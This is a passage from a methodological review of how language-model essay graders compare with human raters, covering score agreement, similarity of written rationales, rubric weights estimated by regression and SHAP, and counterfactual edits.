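The formula gives the same value to every passage a tutor cites for a criterion. If a tutor gives a story 4 out of 6 for its characters and cites three passages, the formula averages 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the reconstructed mark, however much they mattered to the tutor, because the average is still 0.67. Removing all three drops the average to 0, as if the tutor had given no marks for characters. Talsania and colleagues give no figures for removing passages, so it isn't clear how often a criterion lost its last one.

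The effect of removing criterion scores is built in as well. The reconstructed mark is a weighted sum,

$$\text{mark} = 40 \times \sum_r w_r\,p_r$$

so dropping a criterion removes its term. The weights depend largely on how much *p* varies across a tutor's essays. On average, removing description lowered the mark by 34% and removing theme by 23%, while the opening, ending and plot each made a difference of less than 1%. In a further check, the researchers sorted six criteria into important and unimportant ones on the basis of these results, removed them again, and found a drop of about 25% for the important ones and less than 1% for the others. This repeats the earlier calculation and can't confirm it independently.

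Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed the structure of explanations, not the causes of the scores. The tutors never rescored an essay. Researchers could test whether a cited passage affected the score by rewriting it and having comparable tutors mark both versions of the essay.

Other results in the paper depend less on the formula. The number of passages tutors cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total marks. But tutors cite passages to criticise as well as to praise, so the count would predict marks poorly even if every cited passage had influenced the tutor. One tutor, for example, cited four passages about the characters in a story and gave the story a third of the marks available for character.

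The tutors also fell into two groups by the reasons they stated. One group cited an average of 1.68 passages per essay about accuracy, compared with 0.68 in the other, which spread its attention more evenly over storytelling. Differences in severity, measured by tutors' average marks, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in marks. Neither the essay nor the tutor's severity explained another 15%. If some tutors cared more about accuracy and others about plot, the effect on marks would mostly be in that 15%, mixed with random error.

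### Keeping several raters' views

Most scoring systems learn from a single reference score per essay, usually the average of the raters' scores. Gaudeau (2025), in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, objects that this discards information. If three raters give one essay scores of 3, 3 and 3 and another scores of 1, 3 and 5, both get a reference score of 3, although the raters agree only about the first.

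Gaudeau's paper, a research plan without results, proposes training a system on each rater's scores separately. In one version, a shared network would have a separate output for each rater, and the spread of the outputs would show how confident to be in the score. Davani and colleagues tried this kind of design on hate speech and emotion in 2022, and it did better than a model trained on the raters' combined labels. Gaudeau knew of no attempt to use it for essay scoring.

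A teacher could use such a system to identify essays that are likely to divide raters, but not to learn why, since the training data would still contain only scores. The system could also reproduce raters' mistakes along with their legitimate differences of opinion. Rater 1's strict reading of the house task went against the guidance from her training, and a system that learned to imitate her would probably learn that strictness.

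### Which human standard?

"Scoring as human raters do" could mean matching one rater. This makes sense for a teacher who wants help marking by her own standards, but less for an exam, where the standard would depend on who happened to mark the essay. In the 1961 study, even a model that perfectly reproduced the average view of all readers would have correlated with a typical single reader at about 0.56, the square root of 0.31.

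Matching human scores could also mean scoring within the range of human raters, or matching their average. A range is only useful if it is fairly narrow, and on most papers in the 1961 study, almost any grade would have matched some reader's. The average is much more stable. The averages of two panels of 53 such readers would correlate at about 0.96, by the standard formula for averaging raters. But the average is stable because it cancels out disagreements about what good writing is. A panel with more lawyers or more English teachers might produce a different average.

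The remaining option is to follow the rubric. By that standard human raters can be wrong, as Rater 3 was when she took marks off for a quality the scale didn't mention. This is the best standard for an exam if students and universities have been told what its scores mean. But a rubric doesn't cover every case. The scale in Lumley's study put relevance and clarity under one criterion without explaining how to score a clear answer to the wrong question. Raters then have to use the examiners' guidance, and where that doesn't cover the case either, the range of trained raters' judgments is the best available guide.

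The rubric can show whether a model should consider a quality at all, but it often doesn't specify how much weight to give it. A study that finds a model giving grammar more weight than a human rater does should therefore also report how much weight other trained raters give it on the same essays.

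## Do models' written reasons resemble human raters' comments?

Researchers can directly compare a model's comments on an essay with a rater's. This compares only their stated reasons, and a human comment can also leave out what actually affected the score, as Rater 3's remark about spelling did. The results depend heavily on how researchers decide whether two comments are alike.

### Seven models and thirty Chinese emails

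*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) used emails that 30 US college students wrote in Mandarin for a task from an Advanced Placement Chinese exam. Students replied to a friend who had asked how the climate was changing where they lived and how this affected people's lives. Two certified raters scored the emails from 0 to 6, using a guide that covers task completion, delivery and language use.

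One of these raters then prompted seven language models with the guide and some scored examples, several of which may have been the rater's own. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all seven. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the rater, with a QWK of 0.86, compared with 0.87 between the two human raters.

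To compare the justifications, Hua and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions of two vectors *X* and *Y* are:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i X_i Y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i X_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i Y_i^2}}$$

For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

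The table shows the average similarity between each model's justifications and the rater's, with the number of emails in brackets:

| Model | QWK with the rater | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) | none |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) | 0.57 (2) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) | not reported |
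| o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) | 0.52 (4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) | 0.37 (4) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) | 0.39 (4) |

Hua and colleagues' figures don't support the claim in their discussion that similarity was "consistently higher" when a model's score matched the rater's. Six of the seven models had a higher average similarity when the scores were a point apart, although for Gemini 2.0 that average comes from a single email and for GPT-4o the difference is less than 0.01. Only Gemini 1.5 had a higher average when the scores matched.

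These results don't establish the opposite, that justifications grow more alike when scores differ. Only GPT-3.5's rise in similarity is more than twice its standard error, and one such result among several comparisons isn't surprising. For all four models with data, similarity was lower when scores differed by two points than by one, which fits the claim better, but each of those averages is based on two to four emails. The table leaves out two of the 30 emails for Gemini 1.5 and half of them for Gemini 2.0.

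Hua and colleagues also suggest that the models with better score agreement wrote justifications more like the rater's. But across the seven models, the correlation between QWK and same-score similarity is only 0.07. GPT-4o had the highest QWK and Gemini 1.5 the lowest, but their same-score similarity was almost identical. The most similar justifications came from o1, whose QWK of 0.66 is below the usual minimum of 0.70.

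The researchers also plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Justifications for high-scoring emails lay closer together than those for low-scoring ones. The researchers take this as a sign of similar reasoning, but there may just be less to say about strong emails. If an email has few mistakes, most graders will write that it answers the friend's questions and reads smoothly, whatever they paid most attention to.

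### What does a similarity of 0.45 mean?

A similarity of 0.45 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Two comments on different emails might reach 0.45 just because both discuss task completion, delivery and language use. Hua and colleagues give no average for such pairs. They also had no comments from the second rater, so they couldn't check how closely one human's comments resemble another's.

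*CLARA* (2026), which tests software for analysing group discussions, compares a language model's analyses with those of education researchers. They independently assessed ten discussions on seven qualities, such as communication and how the group handled conflict. Measured by average cosine similarity, the model's analyses were slightly closer to an expert's (0.48) than another expert's were (0.44). The study used different software to make the vectors, so its 0.44 isn't a benchmark for the Chinese emails, but it shows that a figure in that range need not mean that the model's reasons are unusual.

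The same study gives a reason to distrust cosine similarity as a measure. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated from 1 to 5 whether two analyses identified the same behaviour and reached similar conclusions. For communication, human–model pairs had higher cosine similarity than pairs of humans but a lower average rating (3.00 against 3.63). The grading model's scores for communication were about as close to the experts' scores as the experts' were to each other. The sample was only ten discussions, and over all seven qualities the two kinds of pair had nearly equal ratings (3.50 and 3.43).

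The similarity of two comments' wording doesn't always show whether they make the same judgment. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) prints comments from two 2024 versions of GPT-4o on the same essays, with their similarity on BERTScore, another measure that uses vectors. One version wrote that an essay's conclusion "is missing", and the other that it "is weak". The two comments scored 0.73, even though they can't both be right. On another essay, both versions found the grammar acceptable and recommended more variety in sentence length, but one used bullet points and a long quotation, and the pair scored 0.49.

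The way Hua and colleagues prepared their texts makes such errors more likely. Before making the vectors, they deleted all non-English characters and removed common words using a standard list, which includes "not". A comment such as "Student wrote 我觉 instead of 我觉得", which points out a missing character in the Chinese for "I think", would be reduced to "wrote instead". "Ideas are not connected" and "Ideas are connected" would both become "ideas connected".

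### Counting the problems that comments mention

Other researchers code each comment by what it says about the essay. Wang and colleagues did this for comments on 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students writing in English as a second language. Human assessors and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B) scored each review from 1 to 10 on nine criteria, including use of sources, structure, coherence and grammar, and could add comments.

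Score agreement was poor even among the humans. The three assessors who read the most essays had QWKs of 0.25 to 0.41 with one another, and the models had at most 0.24 with any of them. On the looser measure of agreement within one point, the human pairs agreed on 65% to 79% of essays, and the best human–model pair agreed on 88%.

The researchers had a newer version of GPT-4o list every writing problem that each comment mentioned. The model then recorded whether the comment pointed to a particular passage, suggested an improvement, or gave a correction the student could copy. Two people checked samples of its output and found it mostly accurate.

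The models commented on every criterion and always found a problem, but the humans were less thorough. One assessor commented on grammar in 92% of the essays and on the logic of the structure in fewer than 1%, but scored both. A missing comment therefore doesn't show that a rater ignored that quality, and a comparison limited to written comments will miss many of the raters' reasons.

The number of problems a model listed depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's comments averaged 2.1 problems each when it received all nine questions at once and 6.1 when it received each question separately. Yet the average score over the nine criteria rose slightly, from about 6.2 to 6.4, so most of the additional problems probably had little effect on the scores.

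Within each condition, lower scores tended to come with more problems, with correlations of −0.17 to −0.47 for the humans and −0.23 to −0.56 for the models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the assessments are valid. But the models gave each score before writing the comment, so they could have produced the same pattern by listing more faults to fit a low score.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo check whether the corrections in the comments referred to problems that were in the essays. It rejected more of the human corrections than of the models'. The researchers then reviewed ten of the rejected human corrections and found that six referred to real problems. The human comments were therefore probably more accurate than the check suggested.

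The study doesn't record whether a human and a model found the same problems. If a rater criticized an essay's weak evidence and missing citations while a model flagged two long sentences, each comment would count as identifying two problems, and the comments might be considered equally specific and helpful. Wang and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the problems to future work.

Studies that code comments by their style have the same limitation. Gülden, Bilge and Kanık Uysal (2026), in *Statistical and qualitative analysis of ChatGPT and human raters*, asked three experts and the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to score 14 Turkish students' texts and justify the scores. Agreement was good on the total score but moderate to weak on separate traits such as content and organization. The experts gave better explanations and interpretations, while ChatGPT tended to be vague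 and repeat itself. Both were constructive and supportive. These differences and similarities in style don't show whether ChatGPT and the experts found the same faults in the texts.

*HEART* (2026), a test of emotional-support conversations, comes closer to comparing the reasons themselves. People and language models chose the better of two replies and explained why, and the researchers coded the explanations for the same list of themes. When the two sides preferred the same reply, they matched on 68% of the themes, meaning that both mentioned a theme or both left it out. But shared omissions can make this figure high by chance. If each side mentions a theme at random in one explanation out of five, both will mention it 4% of the time and both will omit it 64% of the time, for a total of 68%. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often each theme came up.

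### Same score, opposite verdicts

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) prints the comments in full for three answers from a mock Thai bar exam, so readers can check the match themselves. Three examiners (A, B and C) and 26 language models scored 15 law essays out of 10. All had the question, the official answer and the exam's grading rules.

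The rules consider both whether the student's final answer matches the official one and how good the reasoning is. A wrong final answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points. A right one with "somewhat acceptable" reasoning earns 2 to 5, so a score of 4 can go to either a wrong or a right answer.

In one question, three partners sell grilled chicken, and one of them orders 100,000 baht worth of chicken over the objections of the other two, who refuse the delivery. According to the official answer, the supplier can demand payment from all three. Section 1033 of the Thai code forbids a partner from making a contract that another partner opposes, but it applies only among the partners. Section 1050 makes them all liable to outsiders for ordinary business debts.

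Examiner B and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave one student's answer a 4. Their comments, in English translation, make these points:

| Point | Examiner B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the supplier can claim from | Wrong conclusion | Close enough to the official answer | Opposite |
| Difference between Sections 1033 and 1050 | Missing | Missing | Same |
| Liability to outsiders under Section 1050 | Partly recognised | No separate credit | B only |
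| Basic law of partnerships | Not mentioned | Identified, with two sections cited | Claude only |

The two graders make four points in total, one of which they share. That similarity is real, because both noticed the distinction that the question depends on. But they disagree about whether the student got the answer right, which is the first thing the student would want to know.

The scores match partly by coincidence, because B and Claude disagreed about both the conclusion and the reasoning, and the two disagreements cancel out in the score. The researchers inferred from B's comment that B considered the answer wrong but the reasoning good, while Claude judged the answer right and the reasoning somewhat acceptable. Good reasoning would have earned 7 or 8 if B had accepted the conclusion, and the rules would have allowed only 1 or 2 if Claude had rejected it.

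Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted the conclusion, while Examiner C, like B, rejected it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that this was the only one of the 15 answers on which these three models disagreed with the examiners about whether the final answer was right. They printed comments for only three answers, so readers can't tell how often graders gave the same score for different reasons.

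Another of the three shows why it isn't enough to check whether two comments mention the same thing. In that question, a company had replaced its directors, and a supplier dealt with the old ones without knowing this. The decisive rule, Section 1023/1, protects outsiders who act in good faith. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave one student's answer a 7, but Claude credited the student with relying on Section 1023/1, while GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the student didn't use it explicitly. Claude evidently didn't identify the omission that GPT-5.4 Pro did, although the researchers conclude that the graders identified the same one, since all the justifications for such answers name the section.

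### Same reason, different scores

Graders can also agree on a fault and disagree about how much it matters. Examiner A and Claude both objected that another student's answer to the same question didn't cite Section 1023/1, but Examiner A gave the answer 1 point and Claude gave it 5.5. Examiner B also noticed the omission, but considered the rule implicit in the argument and gave the answer 7 points.

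The exam's rules don't specify how many points to deduct for such an omission. On the three answers where this came up, examiner A gave 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two of the 26 models averaged at least 5 on these answers, closer to B's and C's scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano averaged below 4.5, and it scored only two of the three as strictly as A did. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with one another nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did.

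Even a single grader may give essays different scores but the same comment. One assessor in Wang and colleagues' study wrote "Decent number of citations" on three essays and scored them 6, 7 and 8. Some of this variation may be random error, or the assessor may have noticed differences without mentioning them in the comment.

Models may write comments similar to human raters' even when their scores differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had language models evaluate science teaching materials and asked two human raters whether they agreed with the evaluations. Claude tended to score low and had the lowest agreement on scores, but the raters still found its reasoning and suggestions convincing. This is weaker evidence than a match between comments that people and models wrote separately, because it is easier to agree with a suggestion after reading it than to come up with it independently.

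A better comparison of essay comments would list every point that either grader makes and record which quality of the writing it concerns, which passage it refers to, whether it is praise or criticism, and how much it changed the score. Graders usually don't state how much a point changed the score, so researchers would have to ask them. The people matching the points shouldn't know which comments came from a model. They should also match two human raters' comments on the same essay, to show how much agreement to expect from trained people, and comments on different essays that received the same score, to show how much agreement comes from using the same rubric.

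## Do models weigh the parts of a rubric as human raters do?

A grader's comments show what the grader noticed, but rarely how much each point counted toward the score. To estimate that, researchers take a large set of scored essays and find the weights that best reproduce the scores.

### Estimating weights from a model's feedback

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini) and three Meta models (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout), all from 2025 or earlier. The models graded 1,783 ASAP letters about computers, 1,569 ASAP stories about patience, and 1,917 essays from DREsS. They gave each piece an overall score and an explanation, and also scored individual traits of the stories and the DREsS essays.

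The researchers then counted the praise and criticism in the feedback. They listed words that go with each trait, such as "spelling" and "punctuation" for conventions, and used software to find the sentences containing those words and classify them as positive, negative or neutral. Each story had eight counts, one of praise and one of criticism for each of its four traits. They trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict a model's overall score from these counts.

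To see which counts the predictions depended on, they used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose XGBoost's prediction for a story is 7 before any counts are included. Adding the praise for ideas raises the prediction to 8, adding only the criticism of conventions lowers it to 6.5, and adding both gives 7.8. The praise raises the prediction by 1 point if it is added first and 1.3 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.15. The same calculation gives the criticism −0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between 7 and 7.8. With eight counts, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added. A count's importance is the average size of its SHAP value over all the essays, ignoring its sign.

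On the stories, GPT-3.5's scores depended most on criticism of conventions (0.29 points), style (0.27) and organization (0.23). For GPT-4.1, praise for ideas was far ahead at 0.61, and nothing else exceeded 0.26. GPT-5 mini was more balanced, with criticism of style at 0.32 and praise for ideas at 0.31. The table adds praise and criticism together and shows each trait's share of the total:

| Essays | Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
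|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP stories | Ideas | 19% | 44% | 32% |
| | Organization | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| | Style | 28% | 13% | 33% |
| | Conventions | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| DREsS essays | Content | 62% | 28% | 32% |
| | Organization | 20% | 33% | 42% |
| | Language | 17% | 39% | 27% |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that different models rely on different traits. The same model also relies on different traits for different essays. GPT-3.5 relied least on ideas when grading the stories but mostly on content when grading DREsS. GPT-4.1 relied mostly on ideas for the stories and mostly on language for DREsS.

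These figures may not be weights in the ordinary sense. In every example that Mathew and colleagues print from these two sets, the model's overall score is the sum of its trait scores. If that holds generally, a point for conventions always counts as much as a point for ideas. A trait would then have a large share because its scores vary a lot between essays, or because the model's comments on it follow its scores closely. Praise for conventions may matter little (0.02 to 0.10 points) just because it is rare, since no model devoted more than 10% of its praise to conventions.

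The counts also come from feedback that the model wrote after giving the score, as in Wang and colleagues' study, so it could have written the feedback to fit the score. Mathew and colleagues found that praise went with high scores and criticism with low ones. This shows that the feedback is consistent with the scores, but not that it contains the model's actual reasons for them. They acknowledge that the method assumes XGBoost approximates the model's scoring reasonably well, but give no figure for how well it predicted the scores.

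The study applied this analysis only to the models' scores. The human raters left no comments to count, so there is no human profile to compare with those in the table. The models' scores also didn't match the human raters' scores. The highest QWK between a model and a human rater was 0.34, compared with 0.72 between the two ASAP raters. Adding two scored examples to the prompt raised the highest model-human QWK to 0.47. The study therefore can't show that graders with matching scores had different reasons.

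### Short essays, small errors and extreme scores

Mathew and colleagues also read essays on which human and model scores were far apart. They found that the models scored short, undeveloped essays higher than human raters did if the essays addressed the question, and scored well-developed essays with small errors lower. For example, a DREsS essay of under 100 words recommended exercise as a hobby for students. The human score was 3 out of 15, the lowest possible, while the six models gave it between 4.5 and 7.5. In contrast, a story about waiting patiently for a new puppy got 12 out of 12 from the human rater, 9 from GPT-5 mini and 7 from GPT-4.1.

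Small errors explain only part of the gap on the puppy story. GPT-4.1 took off two points for conventions and one each for ideas, organization and style. Some apparent errors in ASAP essays come from the collection, which replaces names and places with codes to protect privacy. In its feedback on another story, GPT-5 mini counted these codes as mistakes and advised the student to remove them. The human rater gave that story, about wanting to watch a film, 12 points, and GPT-5 mini gave it 3. The story is a fragment full of question marks, which look like a transcriber's marks for illegible handwriting, so the human rater may have read a longer text than the model did.

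An older study of the same ASAP tasks, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), measured essay length and errors directly and correlated them with scores from human raters, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On the letters about computers, length correlated at 0.74 with the first rater's scores, 0.66 with Llama 2's and 0.20 with GPT-3.5's. The number of misspelled words correlated slightly positively with the rater's scores (0.14) and slightly negatively with GPT-3.5's (−0.12). Kundu and Barbosa suggest that human graders may have trouble identifying errors consistently and lowering grades for them.

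But longer essays have room for more errors, and they also get higher scores. A regression separates the two effects by estimating how scores change with errors among essays of the same length. With two features, the weight of the first is

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\,r_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the features' correlations with the scores and ρ is their correlation with each other. All three variables are in standard deviations. Kundu and Barbosa don't report the correlation between length and misspellings, but if it were 0.4, the results would be:

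| | First human rater | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with misspellings | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Correlation of scores with length | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Weight of misspellings | −0.19 | −0.24 |
| Weight of length | 0.81 | 0.30 |

On this assumption, the human rater does penalise misspellings, and almost as heavily as GPT-3.5. The human rater's weight on misspellings is negative whenever length and misspellings correlate above 0.19. The graders still differ, because the human rater gives misspellings less than a quarter as much weight as length, while GPT-3.5 gives them four-fifths as much.

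Newer models' scores on ASAP essays also tend to track length less closely than human raters' scores do. In the ASAP 2.0 study by Rangel and Davalos, the median rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for the models and 0.73 for the human raters. Across the seven writing tasks, the models agreed best with the raters where these two correlations were closest (the gap between the correlations had a rank correlation of −0.86 with agreement).

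Model scores track essay length more closely than human scores do on some sets of essays but not on others. Kucia and colleagues found that on DREsS, length correlated about equally with human scores (0.37) and with those of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024 (0.39). On ELLIPSE, whose writers are all English learners, length correlated more strongly with the model's scores (0.33) than with the human raters' scores (0.18).

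The evidence that models avoid extreme scores is stronger, but one common way of showing it is misleading. Mathew and colleagues grouped essays by human score and found that models scored the weakest essays higher than humans did and the strongest ones lower. A second human rater would show the same pattern, because some of the first rater's extreme scores are due to chance and the second rater doesn't repeat those errors. The two ASAP raters correlate at 0.72, so when the first scores essays two standard deviations below average, the second scores them only about 1.4 below on average.

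Comparing the spread of scores avoids this problem. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of the 72 essays that human raters scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of the 79 they scored 1. In Kundu and Barbosa's study, Llama 2 gave no letter about computers more than 4 out of 6.

### Is harsher the same as heavier?

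Kucia and colleagues compared human and model scores trait by trait. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar and conventions in ELLIPSE more than a point below the human raters on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points below. The researchers take this to mean that the model "focuses heavily on formal correctness", while human raters are more lenient if the message is clear.

But severity isn't weight. Like the harsh grader in the first section, a model that takes a point off everyone's grammar score still ranks the essays the same way. To find out whether the model also ranked essays differently on grammar, we can remove the effects of severity and spread from QWK with Uto's approximation from the first section. The last column below is the correlation this gives. The figures are for the shorter of two prompts, which listed only the names of the traits and the scale:

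| Collection | Trait | Model minus human score | QWK | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| | Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| | Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| | Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| | Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| | Organization | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
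| | Language | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The model seems nearly three times as good at judging cohesion as grammar when measured by QWK, but only slightly better when measured by the approximate correlation. On DREsS, the model was harshest on language, but its language scores followed the human ones more closely than its content or organization scores did. Most of the disagreement about grammar therefore comes from how strictly the model grades it.

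Kucia and colleagues point out that their prompts didn't mention a student's age or first language, so the model may have compared learners' English with a native speaker's, which may be the wrong standard for these writers. The model was about as harsh on grammar and conventions when the prompt included the full rubric. This harshness was also consistent enough to show up in a sample of five essays, so a school could measure it with little effort and add the missing points back.

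### Human and model marks compared on the same features

Comparing weights fairly requires scoring the same essays with humans and models, then regressing both sets of scores on the same features. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, did this with psychology assignments from three UK universities. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the work out of 100, as university staff had done. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

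The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. Many of these overlap, so they used principal component analysis to combine them into six components that don't correlate with one another. Then they regressed the human marks and a weighted average of the three models' marks on the components, allowing for differences between the universities. The table gives the change in mark for each unit of a component over 608 assignments, with standard errors in brackets:

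| Component | Human marks | Models' average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.08) |
| Length and density of information | 0.98 (0.19) | 0.84 (0.09) |
| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.11 (0.22) | 0.01 (0.10) |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.52 (0.26) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| Informal style | 0.14 (0.41) | −0.11 (0.19) |
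| Variation in marks explained | 11.1% | 38.5% |

Length was the strongest predictor of both the models' marks and the human markers', and vocabulary was the second strongest of the reliable predictors. Relative to length, vocabulary had more weight in the models' marks than in the human ones (0.87 against 0.59). Sentence complexity, which Corsi and colleagues stress most, predicted only the models' marks.

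The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because the human estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval, from −0.32 to 0.34, just reaches the models' figure. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 would have a standard error of 0.19 and wouldn't be statistically significant. The real standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both estimates come from the same assignments. The gap is twice as wide for conversational versus formal style (0.66, with a standard error of 0.29, again assuming independence), although neither the human estimate nor the models' is significant on its own. With six components to compare, one gap of that size could also have arisen by chance.

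A clearer difference is that the 33 features explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' averaged marks but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging accounts for a little of this gap, since the features explained 32% to 36.5% of the variation in each model's own marks. Random error in the human marks can't account for all of it either. Published correlations between two markers of comparable university work start at about 0.47. Even with a correlation that low, if the features explained 38.5% of the variation in error-free human marks, they would explain 18% (0.47 × 38.5%) of the variation in one marker's marks, which is still more than the actual 11.1%. The human markers were probably responding to things the features don't capture, such as whether the psychology was right.

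The study also comes closest to testing whether graders who agree more use more similar evidence. Agreement was highest at Cambridge, where the best combination of models reached a QWK of 0.62, yet 27 of the 33 features correlated more strongly with the models' marks than with the human ones. At Nottingham, where the best QWK was only 0.42, this was true of just 14. Graders who agreed more didn't rely on surface features more similarly, although three universities are too few to establish a pattern. The regression in the table pools all three, so it doesn't show the weights at Cambridge.

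The regression also doesn't show how the models apply a rubric, because the prompts included little or no rubric. Corsi and colleagues used the prompts that had produced the smallest errors on a separate set of assignments. The prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and those for GPT-5.4 contained only a short description of the grade boundaries.

### Why the weights are unstable

Corsi and colleagues combined their features because regression weights become unreliable when features are closely correlated. Trait scores have the same problem. In Kundu and Barbosa's results, the five ASAP++ traits correlated almost equally with the first rater's overall scores, from 0.63 for conventions and organization to 0.67 for word choice. Essay length correlated with each trait at 0.63 to 0.68.

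Content correlated with the overall scores at 0.66, and conventions at 0.63. If the two traits correlate with each other at 0.9, the formula above gives them weights of 0.49 and 0.19, so content seems to matter more than twice as much. In another sample of essays, their correlations with the overall scores might be 0.64 and 0.65. The weights would then be 0.29 and 0.39, and conventions would seem to matter more. Two samples of 200 essays could easily differ by this much, and both sets of weights predict the scores equally well. If the traits correlated with each other at only 0.4, the same change would move the weights from 0.49 and 0.44 to 0.45 and 0.47.

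SHAP doesn't remove the problem. If a model usually praises ideas and organization together, XGBoost can predict the score from either count, and small chance variations in the data determine which one it uses more. This could explain part of the difference between GPT-4.1's profile and GPT-5 mini's.

Principal components are more stable, but they don't match the rubric's criteria. Corsi and colleagues can therefore report that markers reward a mixture of length and dense information, but they can't tell which of the two raises the score.

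Some graders may not separate the traits. A human rater's overall impression can carry over into every trait score, a pattern called a halo effect. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for separate traits inside 25 small open-weight models that were not trained to follow instructions. They shifted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with one trait and recorded the change in its score. On an essay with damaged grammar, for instance, they compared the effects of the grammar and vocabulary directions. On average, the matching direction raised the score hardly more than the wrong one, even in the seven models that agreed best with human raters. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the models merge traits that raters keep apart or reproduce a halo effect in human ratings. In either case, a precise weight for grammar alone would mean little for these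 models.

Regression is still useful for questions that don't depend on dividing credit between overlapping traits. It can estimate the combined weight of grammar, spelling and punctuation much more reliably than the weight of each. Using the difference between the human and model scores as the outcome also tests directly whether a feature has more weight in one grader's scores than in the other's. Corsi and colleagues ran two separate regressions, which allow only a rough calculation of that difference in weight.

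Another method is to test whether a feature predicts human scores after controlling for the model's score. Rangel and Davalos found that among essays with the same median model score, length still correlated with the human scores at 0.64. Human raters are therefore responding to something that correlates with length and that the models largely miss or discount. No regression on finished essays can fully show whether they are responding to the number of words or the development of ideas.

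## Does the score change when the quality named in the rubric changes?

Researchers can separate qualities that usually go together by changing one of them in a copy of the essay. The copy is a counterfactual essay, which differs from the original in one quality and stays as close to it as possible in everything else. A grader scores both versions, and the researchers average the difference over *n* essays:

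$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(S_t^{\text{edited}} - S_t^{\text{original}}\right)$$

In the worked example, the human's score was 0.8*C* + 0.2*L* and the model's was 0.2*C* + 0.8*L*. If an editor improves the language of every essay by one standard deviation without changing the content, the human's scores rise by 0.2 and the model's by 0.8. These increases equal the graders' weights for language, however strongly the two traits correlate. But if the edit also improves the content by half a standard deviation, the scores rise by 0.6 and 0.9, which makes the graders look much more alike than they are.

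The test also needs edits that shouldn't matter, because without them a grader that reacted to every change would seem sensitive to every quality tested. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made both kinds of edits to scientific claims. Seven model judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

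### Essays written to fool e-rater

Researchers tested scoring engines with specially written texts long before language models could grade. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that e-rater, the engine ETS used, would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers also scored the essays.

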